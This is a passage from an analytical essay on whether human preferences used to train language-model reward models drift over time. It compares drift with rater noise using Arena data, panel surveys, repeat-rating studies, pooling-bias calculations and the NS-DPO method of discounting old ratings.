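Individual preferences can change even when their average stays flat. Suppose long answers win 70% of comparisons on both medical and casual questions. A year later they win 80% on medical questions and 60% on casual ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall share is still 70%, but a reward model that learned the old split for each topic is now wrong by ten percentage points on both. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out in their overall figure. Gostev's data show that absolute verdicts changed by different amounts across topics. Rejections in mathematics started at around 25 to 27% and fell substantially, while those in creative writing fell less.

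The win rate between two models can also stay the same while voters' preferences for particular traits change. The stronger model might win because its answers are both more accurate and longer. If voters came to care more about accuracy and less about length, it could keep winning just as often. A reward model that kept the old weights on accuracy and length would then score long answers too highly, and a developer who looked only at the win rate would not notice.

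LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis by the same website under its later name, provides some direct evidence on traits. It estimates how much an answer's style affects votes and describes the result as "fairly stable" over time. That supports treating preferences about style as fixed, although the post gives no indication of how much change its estimates could have missed, and most of its data come from a little over three months in 2025. The post also shows that relative scores can move for reasons unrelated to preferences. A new interface let users continue a conversation after voting and passed the winning answer on to the next two models. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, which lowered their scores.

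Individuals' judgements can change even when the average across a crowd does not. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained a separate model on each participant's moral choices from one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of the four settings, the predictions for some participants became worse over time. An assistant that adapts to one user would therefore be more exposed to drift than one trained on the average judgements of thousands of people.

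### Slower change in values

Some ratings depend on views that people held long before they used a chatbot, such as those on abortion or free speech. Sociologists study how these views change by asking the same people the same questions every few years. A different answer may reflect a lasting change or a temporary departure from a settled view, and researchers need at least three rounds to tell which.

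Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this for 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. They used data from 2006 to 2014, in which each person answered three times over four years. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, their model is

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\phi\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\, y_1\big]$$

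The weight φ shows whether a person's more recent answer is more informative than their earlier one. If people have settled views and fluctuate around them, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes in their views last, the second answer is more informative and φ rises towards 1.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all the changes had been temporary, about 129 of those 257 people would have given the new answer again in the third round. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. Most of the 183 questions had similar results, and none showed lasting change in more than 5% of people.

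This method misses a change when everyone shifts in the same direction, because α absorbs it, so it could have missed a change like the one on Arena. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a second method that also tests for changes in the average answer. They applied it to 536 cases, each a question in one of the survey's three panels. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A model with no lasting change in individuals and no change in the average fitted acceptably in 83% of cases.

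In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch disputed the emphasis on settled views, using longer surveys and finding strong evidence that people do change persistently, though only by small amounts. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change Lersch found at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Even if everyone moved that far in the same direction, a 70% majority would change by only two or three percentage points. Edelmann and colleagues then analysed 609 questions from five countries. After setting aside temporary fluctuation, they measured how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the survey rather than from differences they already had at the start. The median was 9%, and no question exceeded 26%.

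One exception was confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch, which had a φ of 0.95 in the group that Kiley and Vaisey followed from 2008 to 2012. A new president took office during that period, though the question's wording stayed the same. "Good enough" has a similar problem when people apply it to AI, because the wording on Arena's button stayed the same while the models that people could compare an answer with kept improving. Views on gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when political leaders were changing their positions. On several other questions, adults under 30 changed more than older adults.

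None of these surveys covered chatbot answers, but they suggest that ratings several years old are less of a concern where they rest on settled moral or political views than where they record whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic's 2022 ratings are now about four years old, the length of one of these panels. A developer who reuses them has better reason to trust what they imply about most social values than to trust the crowdworkers' standard for an acceptable answer, because the crowdworkers formed that standard when the best available assistants were much weaker.

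## Is the change small beside rater noise?

The second argument for treating preferences as fixed is that people do change their minds, but the effect is tiny compared with other variation in ratings. Testing this requires an estimate of that other variation, which includes disagreement between raters and the inconsistency of a single rater, who may choose differently when she sees the same two answers again.

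A single round of ratings can't separate disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. Suppose 70% of ratings favour the long vaccine answer. The raters could be divided, with 70% always choosing the long answer and 30% never choosing it. Or they could all be undecided, each choosing it 70% of the time. Two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time in either case (0.7² + 0.3²). But if asked again, raters in the divided group always repeat their choice, while undecided raters repeat theirs only 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward gap to both groups, so a developer can only tell them apart by asking the same people twice.

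### Disagreement between raters

How often raters agree depends on what they judge. In *TaP* (2025), raters compared 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and their agreement approached 80%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56% of the time.

Raters with few options often agree by chance, which inflates raw percentage agreement. Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.118 for the persuasiveness judgements and 0.59 in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three people judged each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that ordinary annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time.

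Two raters therefore disagree on between a fifth and nearly half of all pairs. This disagreement is noise if the developer wants the average opinion of a large crowd and the mix of raters stays the same. If the developer wants to please one particular user, only that user's own inconsistency counts as noise, because other people's opinions are the wrong target no matter how many are collected.

### One rater, asked twice

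Few studies ask people to judge the same chatbot answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The team found the slight preferences so unreliable that it tested its reward model only on the strong ones.

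The remaining 32% includes moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be from 57 to 77%, and with only ten people the uncertainty is larger. Three days is too short for much drift, so most of the inconsistency is probably noise, but confirming that would require some people to repeat their judgements on the same day.

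People can be much more consistent when describing answers than when choosing between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the kind of similarity. Choosing between answers requires weighing one merit against another, such as accuracy against brevity, which may cause much of the inconsistency in preferences.

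### The kidney study

In the largest of these repeat-judgement studies, *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, number of children and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions of 60 choices each, about two days apart on average. The team analysed answers from 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Those who completed all five took a little over eight days on average.

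Every session included the same six cases, twice each, with the patients and features in a new order. For each case, the team measured how often each person departed from their own more common answer. The average was 6 to 20%, depending on the case. Two answers from the same person differ more often than that. Someone who departs from her usual answer a fraction e of the time gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e), which is about 11% for the steadiest case and 32% for the least steady. The 32% happens to match the failure rate for chatbot answers after three days.

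Repeating cases both within and between sessions could have separated noise from drift. A session took about 22 minutes, so two different answers within one session are almost certainly noise, while different answers in separate sessions could reflect noise or drift. Write p₁ for the probability that a person chooses patient A in an early session, and p₂ for the probability in a later one. If each answer is an independent draw, then

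$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}_{\text{disagreement between sessions}}-\underbrace{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}_{\text{average disagreement within a session}}=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

The extra disagreement between sessions is the square of the change in preference. The team did not make this comparison, and its stability score pools both kinds of repeat, so the 6 to 20% mixes noise with any drift.

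Small drifts are also very hard to detect by comparing disagreement within and between sessions, because drift adds only the square of the change in probability. If a person's chance of choosing patient A falls from 70% to 60%, disagreement rises only from 45% within sessions to 46% between them. Even a fall from 70% to 40% adds just nine points. Repeat ratings are therefore much better for measuring noise than drift. Comparing a crowd's average on two dates is far more sensitive to drift, provided that its members' preferences move in the same direction.

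The team argues that the changed answers were more than random noise, because people changed them more often on cases they found difficult. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern even if preferences never change. When two options have nearly equal rewards, each choice is close to a coin toss, so repeated choices often differ. The link with difficulty therefore doesn't show whether people's preferences changed or were just weak.

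A separate analysis comes closer to measuring drift. The team trained a simple model on each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions, after correcting for chance agreement. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. If the answers varied only through noise, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart, so this is some evidence of real change within days. However, the relationship is weak (rank correlation −0.12), and the effect of time is hard to separate from that of practice because people had made more choices by the later sessions. The longest gaps also come disproportionately from people who stayed in the study.

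The effect on prediction varied between people. The team split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated cases, and how well their models from successive sessions agreed. Prediction error grew most clearly for the 153 people below the median on both. For models trained on the first session, by the team's regression estimates, these people's error rose from about 27% on the tenth later question to 31% on the 240th, compared with a rise from about 15% to 17% for the 147 people above the median on both.

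Over roughly eight days, the passage of time added two to four percentage points of error, while consistent and inconsistent people differed by 12 to 14 points. That supports the view that noise is the larger problem, but two to four points in about a week is not negligible, and at that pace the added error would soon match the difference between people. The regression assumes that the growth slows with each further question, and the study was too short to check this.

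### Inconsistent scores in existing datasets

Most preference datasets contain few exact repeats, so researchers have looked for near-repeats instead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets with scores up to 100: PRISM, in which people rate chatbot answers in conversations, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful prompts are. They used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with a maximum of 1, and kept pairs rated by the same person, using a threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

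A person can reasonably score two similar prompts differently. The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in each of four pairs, the prompts differed in meaning and one deserved a higher harm score. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the request.

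The rates also depend on the threshold. Fifteen points is about one standard deviation of a rater's own score changes in these datasets. If those changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, whatever causes them.

PRISM contains some exact repeats, where the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases, chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion, and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. Because of how they were chosen, the cases can't be used to estimate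 how often people contradict themselves. But they suggest that when scores for the same answer change a lot, a change in values is seldom the reason.

These are absolute judgements, and asking for comparisons instead might remove some of the inconsistency. Someone who doesn't know what score to give a greeting may still know that she prefers it to an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences. They also accept that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and that a developer can defensibly train on it.

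### Noise and drift on one scale

In the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, relative judgements could have drifted by at most about 0.25 percentage points a month, or 3 points over a year at that rate. The table compares this limit with the noise figures, all as percentages of judgements.

| What changes or differs | Source | Time between judgements | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
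| Two raters disagree | *TaP*; *STATe-of-Thoughts* | not applicable | about 20%; 44% |
| One rater does not repeat her preference | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 3 days | 32% |
| One rater gives two different answers | *Moral Change or Noise?* | minutes to about 8 days | about 11–32% |
| Crowd's relative judgements drift | Chen and colleagues | 1 month; 1 year | at most 0.25 points; 3 points |
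| Crowd's absolute judgements drift | Chen and colleagues | 1 month; 1 year | 1.7 points; 21 points |

For relative judgements, one rater's inconsistency is about 4 to 11 times the largest one-year drift consistent with the Arena data, and roughly 40 to 110 times the largest drift over a five-week labelling window. Drift in absolute judgements is small beside these noise figures for the first few weeks, but about the same size after a year.

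The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to assuming that a rater adds a random amount to the reward gap at each choice and picks the long answer if the total is positive. The standard deviation of these random amounts is π/√3, or about 1.81 reward points, and it provides another common unit for comparing preference change with rater noise. The stronger model won 66.5% of decisive Arena votes in 2024, and raising that share by three points would take an increase of about 0.14 in the reward gap. A year of drift at the Arena limit is therefore about 8% of one standard deviation of the noise. The vaccine example's fall from 70% to 40% changes the gap by 1.25, or about 70% of a standard deviation.

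These comparisons are rough. The Arena figure is a net change across a crowd, so opposite switches cancel out, while a rater's inconsistency includes switches in both directions. The repeat-rating figures may also include some real change in preferences over several days, which would make the noise look larger than it is.

The tasks also differ. The kidney study repeated cases chosen partly because people in a pilot study had disagreed about them to varying degrees. The chatbot study selected pairs in which personal information made a large difference to the answer. Arena voters wrote new prompts each time, and nobody has measured how often they would repeat their own votes on the same answers. The Arena limit comes from 7.4 months of data, and extending it to a year assumes that the change does not speed up. A change as large as the 9.4-point fall in 2023 would approach the lower of the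 noise figures in the table.

None of these differences seems large enough to reverse the result for relative judgements over a few weeks. The claim that preferences change little compared with rater noise is therefore probably correct where developers train on comparisons, and correct for a limited time where they train on scores or thumbs-up buttons. Small drift could still be harmful, because averaging reduces the noise but not the drift.

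### Variation that raters share

Averaging works well only if raters' errors are largely independent, and on Arena they were not. When Chen and colleagues treated votes on different pairs of models as unrelated, the trend in "both are bad" votes had a standard error of 0.07 points a month. When they also allowed for influences shared by everyone voting in the same week, such as a news event or a temporary change to the site, the standard error rose to 0.18, which makes the error variance between six and seven times as large. These shared influences can still cancel out over many months, but adding more votes from the same week does little to reduce them.

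Some shared influences might last much longer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress or distress among paid raters could push their choices in a consistent direction. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over those that move on to practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their choices could shift together.

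Their model of the effect is simple. Let p₀ be the share of ratings that would favour the comforting answer under normal conditions, f the fraction of ratings that people give while distressed, and δ the change in their probability of choosing that answer. The share in the dataset is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose distress affects 20% of the ratings and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those ratings. Its overall win share then rises by 3 points, as much as a full year of drift at the Arena limit. This shift doesn't depend on the number of ratings, so collecting more won't reduce it.

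Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider what happens if raters who work together tend to err together. The effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is only 48. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, but it leaves much more noise in the average than 1,000 independent raters would.

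These numbers are all illustrative. In the version of 30 September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no measurements from preference raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. They think similar conditions could affect preference raters, because some of the same contractors do both kinds of work and some preference tasks involve distressing conversations. They have no direct evidence that these conditions have changed anyone's ratings.

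The two studies of repeated or similar judgements provide only partial support. In the kidney study, the participants who answered the repeated cases consistently, about half of the total, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The team suggests that they may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Either would be a directional change, which doesn't fit the definition of rater noise. However, each person leaned more on the feature she already considered most important, and that feature could differ between people, so the changes need not shift the average in one direction.

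Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who scored similar prompts in PluriHarms less consistently also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters therefore lower the average score as well as adding scatter. But the study compares different people, so it can't show that anyone's standards changed under strain. The scale may also explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

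A shared state of mind would be hard to classify even if researchers found it. Distress that lasts for the whole labelling window biases every rating in the same way, so the data would contain no trend over time. The distress might also disappear when conditions improve. The raters' lasting preferences would then never have changed, but the developer would still have learned the wrong reward.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct test is to check whether individual raters increasingly favour unconditional comfort as they read more distressing material. To run it, a developer would need to know who gave each rating, when, and what that person had read beforehand. If raters' choices stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Outside researchers can look for suggestive patterns in a finished model's answers, such as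 extra comfort only on distressing topics, but the rater-level records belong to the companies that collected them.

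## When does a small drift matter more than large noise?

Even a small drift becomes a larger error than the noise when developers pool enough ratings, because pooling reduces the noise but not the drift. A year of measured drift in relative judgements is small compared with the noise in a single rating, but developers train on thousands of ratings. The drift may still be harmless, because the harm depends more on how the developer uses the pooled figure than on how the drift compares with the noise.

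### Noise shrinks and bias stays

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B on the first day of the labelling window, and the share falls steadily to 55% by the last day. Ratings arrive at an even pace. The developer wants to know the last day's share.

Pooling all the ratings gives 57.5% on average, however many there are. The 2.5-point difference from the true figure is the bias. The pooled figure also varies by chance, with a standard error of

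$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{49.4}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ percentage points}$$

where p is the pooled share and n is the number of independent ratings. At about 400 ratings the standard error is 2.5 points, the same as the bias. At 10,000 it is 0.5 points, a fifth of the bias. The developer's 95% confidence interval then runs from about 56.5 to 58.5%, which excludes the correct answer.

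Five points of drift would have looked negligible beside the noise, since two raters picked at random halfway through the window would disagree 49% of the time. The Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* show the same contrast, where the monthly rise in "both are bad" verdicts is tiny next to the 38-point standard deviation of a single vote but is clear across 1.26 million votes.

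### How many old ratings to keep

The developer can reduce the bias by dropping the oldest ratings, at the cost of more noise. Let D be the total fall in the share over the window (0.05 here) and f the fraction of ratings the developer keeps, counting back from the last day. The average of those ratings is off by Df/2, and there are fn of them. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\text{MSE}(f) = \left(\frac{Df}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{fn}$$

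Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction:

$$f^{*} = \left(\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{D^2\, n}\right)^{1/3} \approx \left(\frac{198}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With fewer than about 200 ratings, the formula gives a fraction above one, so the developer should keep them all. The table shows the results for larger numbers of ratings. "Typical error" is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Ratings | Typical error, all pooled | Best share to keep | Typical error, best share |
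|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3 points | all | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 58% | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 27% | 1.2 points |
| 100,000 | 2.5 points | 13% | 0.5 points |

With 10,000 ratings, discarding the oldest 73% more than halves the error. Gradually reducing the weight of ratings as they age works equally well here if the weighted average age of the ratings is about 13.5% of the full collection period.

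The formula also implies that dropping some old ratings improves the estimate once the drift over the window exceeds about 1.4 standard errors of the pooled figure. That threshold is about 4 points for one user with 300 recorded choices between two options, but only 0.7 points for a crowd with 10,000 ratings of the same question.

Collecting ratings for longer doesn't help if preferences keep moving at the same pace. Suppose the 10,000 ratings came in over three months. It is best to use the most recent 27%, which cover about the last 25 days. If the developer keeps collecting at the same rate for a year, it is still best to use the last 25 days. The typical error also stays at 1.2 points, and the developer can reduce it only by collecting ratings faster.

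All this assumes that the developer knows D. Estimating D from the same ratings is much harder than estimating the share, because the estimated fall over the window has a standard error of about 172/√n points. With 1,000 ratings the standard error is 5.4 points, too large to reliably detect a five-point fall, even though the developer would already do better to drop 42% of the data. The fall reaches twice its standard error only at about 4,700 ratings. Between 400 and 4,700 ratings, the drift is the larger error and the data don't reliably reveal it. A developer in that range who follows normal statistical practice, testing for drift and pooling all the ratings if the result isn't significant, can therefore leave the larger error in the estimate.

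### When the bias does harm

A pooled share of 57.5% still puts A ahead, which is correct on the last day. If the share had fallen from 56% to 48% instead, pooling would give 52% and the ranking would be wrong. In that case, pooling more ratings makes the error more likely. With 400 ratings, chance pushes the pooled share below 50%, giving the right ranking, about one time in five. With 10,000 this almost never happens, but keeping only the most recent 20% of them, the best cutoff in this case, gives the right ranking about 86% of the time.

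Even when the ranking is right, the size of the preference can be wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 57.5% implies a reward gap of 0.30, whereas the true share of 55% implies a gap of 0.20. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by the exponential of ten times the gap. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 20 times as often as B, whereas the last day's preferences would justify giving it about 7 times as often.

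The next table shows what users would get in these two cases and in the earlier vaccine example, where support for the long answer fell from 70% to 40%. The figures are calculated with A and B as the only possible answers and no sampling noise. The last column is the chance that a random user on the last day receives the answer she prefers.

| Share preferring A | A's share of answers, pooled ratings | A's share of answers, last day's preferences | Users who get their preferred answer |
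|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 55% | 95% | 88% | 54.5% pooled, 53.8% last day |
| 56% → 48% | 69% | 31% | 49.2% pooled, 50.8% last day |
| 70% → 40% | 88% | 2% | 42% pooled, 60% last day |

In the first row, the pooled model pleases slightly more people because A is the more popular answer and the model gives it more often. If "harmless" means that average reward doesn't fall, the overstated gap is harmless. But the average leaves out two problems. The 45% of users who prefer B see it one time in 20 instead of one time in eight. The model has also moved further from the reference model than the developer intended, as if the penalty's weight had been 0.066 instead of 0.1. Developers use the penalty partly because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those people rated, so weakening the penalty by accident is a risk, although this example can't show how large.

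In the second row the ranking is wrong, but the loss is only 1.6 points because people are nearly indifferent between the two answers. Small drifts generally cause small losses for this reason. When the share falls steadily, pooling reverses the ranking only if the majority changes sides in the second half of the window, so a five-point fall can reverse only pairs that end between 47.5% and 50%. Serious losses, as in the third row, require a large drift. I think the best defense of the stationary-preference assumption is that although drift may well exceed the noise, a small error in the share usually causes only a small error in what users get.

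Drift matters more when it causes the same error across many prompts. A reward model learns how much weight people give to traits such as length or tone, rather than estimating each pair of answers separately, and most of its training comparisons bear on those weights. Noise in a single comparison pushes the estimate in a random direction, so it tends to average out over many comparisons. But if people are tiring of long answers, the old ratings overstate the preference for length on every prompt where length varies. The number of comparisons that bear on such a trait can be close to the size of the whole dataset, which was 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. For a question about one obscure fact, the number might be three or four, and noise then matters more than drift.

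Measured rates of change suggest that drift matters much more for absolute judgements than for relative ones. At the fastest rate consistent with the 2024 Arena votes, relative judgements would move by 0.75 points in three months, and pooling the ratings would produce a bias of under 0.4 points. That bias would exceed the standard error once there were about 18,000 ratings of the same question, but it would change the trained model's odds by a factor of only about 1.2, which is too small to worry about. Absolute judgements on Arena moved by about five points in three months, the same as in the first example.

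Small drifts matter when the developer is trying to measure an equally small effect. Companies release new versions because of gains of two or three percent. If the old version was rated in spring and the new one in summer, a two-point change in raters' standards can create or hide the whole improvement. Cursor avoided this problem when testing its coding model by comparing the versions on live users over the same period.

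### Discounting old ratings

Son and colleagues apply the fading-weights idea to language models. Their method is called non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), and it changes one thing in ordinary DPO. Each comparison gets a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\left( \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)} \right)$$

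Here aᵢ is the answer the rater preferred, aᵢ′ is the one she rejected, tᵢ is the time step of her rating, and T is the present. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ratings from the latest time step have weight 1, and at γ = 0.95 a rating about 14 steps older counts half as much. As γ approaches 1, the weights become equal and the method becomes ordinary DPO. The developer needs a date on each rating and a value for γ, and training takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO.

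How fast the weights should fade depends on how much preferences can change. Son and colleagues don't assume any particular pattern, such as a steady fall. They assume a limit on the total, called the variation budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^{*}_{t+1} - \theta^{*}_{t} \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

where θ*ₜ stands for the true preference parameters at time t. In a model whose only parameter is the reward gap between A and B, the fall from 60% to 55% uses 0.20 of the budget, because the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20. If the share then climbed back to 60%, the total would be 0.41, though the net change would be zero. The budget counts every movement, so a trend line through real votes can't supply it. The Arena analysis limits the net change in relative judgements and leaves open how much they moved back and forth.

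Their main theorem concerns the regret, which is the average reward of the best model for present preferences minus that of the trained model. With γ = 1 − (B_T/dT)^{1/2}, they derive

$$R_T = \tilde{O}\left(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\right)$$

where d is the number of parameters and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For methods that assume stationary preferences, in a world where preferences really are stationary, Son and colleagues cite bounds that shrink as n to the minus one half. Halving the bound takes four times as many ratings in the stationary case and 16 times as many with drift. Both are upper limits, so they don't show how large the regret actually is.

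The theorem assumes that the model is log-linear, meaning that it scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features, roughly as if training changed only a network's last layer. It also assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that only one set of weights fits each time step's preferences. The reference model's answers must vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature, and the developer must know the variation budget in advance. The number of ratings at each time step must fall between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

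Because of this last assumption, n can grow only if the labelling window gets longer. More data then improves the bound only if the total change in preferences stays limited over the longer window. If preferences keep changing at a constant pace, that total grows in proportion to n and the bound rises as n^(1/4), so it guarantees nothing. The worked example has the same limit, since a longer window at the same pace of change left the error at 1.2 points.

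The bound also can't hold for every pattern of change that the budget allows. A fixed budget allows preferences to stay the same throughout the labelling and then change once, just before the evaluation. No rating reflects that change, so collecting more ratings can't bring the regret close to zero. The proof seems to fail where it replaces a factor of T with a sum over the time steps that remain after each change, because that sum is far too small when the change comes near the end.

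The rate is plausible for a steady drift within a fixed budget. With the recommended γ, the method remembers about √T time steps, which contain about √n ratings, and the noise in an estimate from √n ratings shrinks as n^(−1/4). The window in the worked example does somewhat better because it relies on the fall being steady, and its error shrinks as n^(−1/3).

### Drift in the laboratory

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with eight parameters and 100 time steps of 20 comparisons each. The true parameters stayed constant for the first third of the steps, rotated to a new setting during the second third, and stayed there for the last. NS-DPO ranked over 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A version that used only the latest comparisons matched NS-DPO when its window covered exactly the final third. It was less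 accurate with a longer window and learned more slowly with a much shorter one.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for the language-model tests. In the main experiment, two public reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, replaced the raters. The researchers assigned each of 10,000 comparisons a random time step from 1 to 100. PairRM labelled those before a change point (step 51, 66 or 81), and ArmoRM labelled the rest, including the 500 test comparisons. They also varied how often the two reward models disagreed, from 50% of the training pairs to all of them.

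NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well when the reward models disagreed on up to 70% of pairs. Above that, ordinary DPO fell behind, by up to 20 percentage points when the change came late. Only labels from before the change were outdated, so at 70% disagreement, about 35% of all labels were outdated with the earliest change point and 56% with the latest.

The weights largely explain the result. When the change comes at step 81, old labels make up 80% of the data, and DPO gives them all full weight. Under NS-DPO, with this experiment's γ of 0.95, they carry only 35% of the total weight. The two shares are 65% and 16% for a change at step 66, and 50% and 7% for a change at step 51. Where the two reward models disagree, the old labels therefore outweigh the new ones under DPO when the change comes at step 66 or 81, but not under NS-DPO at any of the three change points.

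The 70% threshold doesn't apply to every dataset. In a second experiment, on 15,000 comparisons built from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO was already ahead at 70% disagreement when the switch was recent. It led by more than ten points when the transition was gradual. A third experiment moved step by step from American survey answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the stationary methods. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend barely helped.

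NS-DPO matched DPO when there was no drift, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm even if the drift is trivial. I would limit that conclusion to large datasets. Over 100 time steps, a discount of 0.95 per step leaves as much information as about 38% of the ratings at full weight, so the noise in an estimated share rises by about 60%. That evidently didn't matter with 10,000 comparisons, but in the worked example with 200 ratings, the same discount would raise the typical error from 4.3 to 5.7 points, even though preferences are drifting.

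These experiments test a much harsher change than anyone has measured. If the two reward models disagree on 70% of pairs, then 70% of the majority verdicts reverse, and in the main experiment they all reverse at once. When a majority shrinks from 60% to 55%, its verdict stays the same. The experiments also leave out most of the noise, because a reward model scores the same pair the same way every time and human raters don't. Only the survey experiment draws labels from probabilities. The experiments therefore can't show whether discounting still helps when drift is small and noise is large.

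Reward accuracy is based only on whether the model ranks each pair correctly, so it doesn't reflect an overstated gap like the one that turned 7 to 1 into 20 to 1. In the helpfulness-and-safety experiment, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know.

### Ratings with real dates

A direct test would take human comparisons with their true dates, train one model with discounting and one without, and check both against later comparisons by the same population. No published study seems to have done this for language models. *PEARL* (2026), a later method for adapting to changed preferences, also relies on simulation. In its main experiments, some users' rewards reverse all at once, so that the best option becomes the worst. The paper acknowledges that real drift is usually gradual and adds a version in which 75% of users change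 over three rounds and then settle, but their final preferences are still the exact reverse of the old ones.

The kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, has the right kind of data but doesn't train a version that discounts older choices. It suggests giving recent choices extra weight for people whose views have changed, and using methods designed for noisy labels for people who choose inconsistently. It also finds that the two are hard to distinguish using an individual's choices. By the rule of thumb, with 300 choices per person, discounting starts to help only when someone's probability of choosing one patient over another shifts by about four percentage points. The real threshold would be higher, because the calculation treats all 300 choices as answers to the same question, and they weren't.

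Delayed ratings of chatbot answers are even scarcer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected too few second ratings to train on, but they propose adding follow-up ratings to standard benchmarks, which would supply the missing dates.

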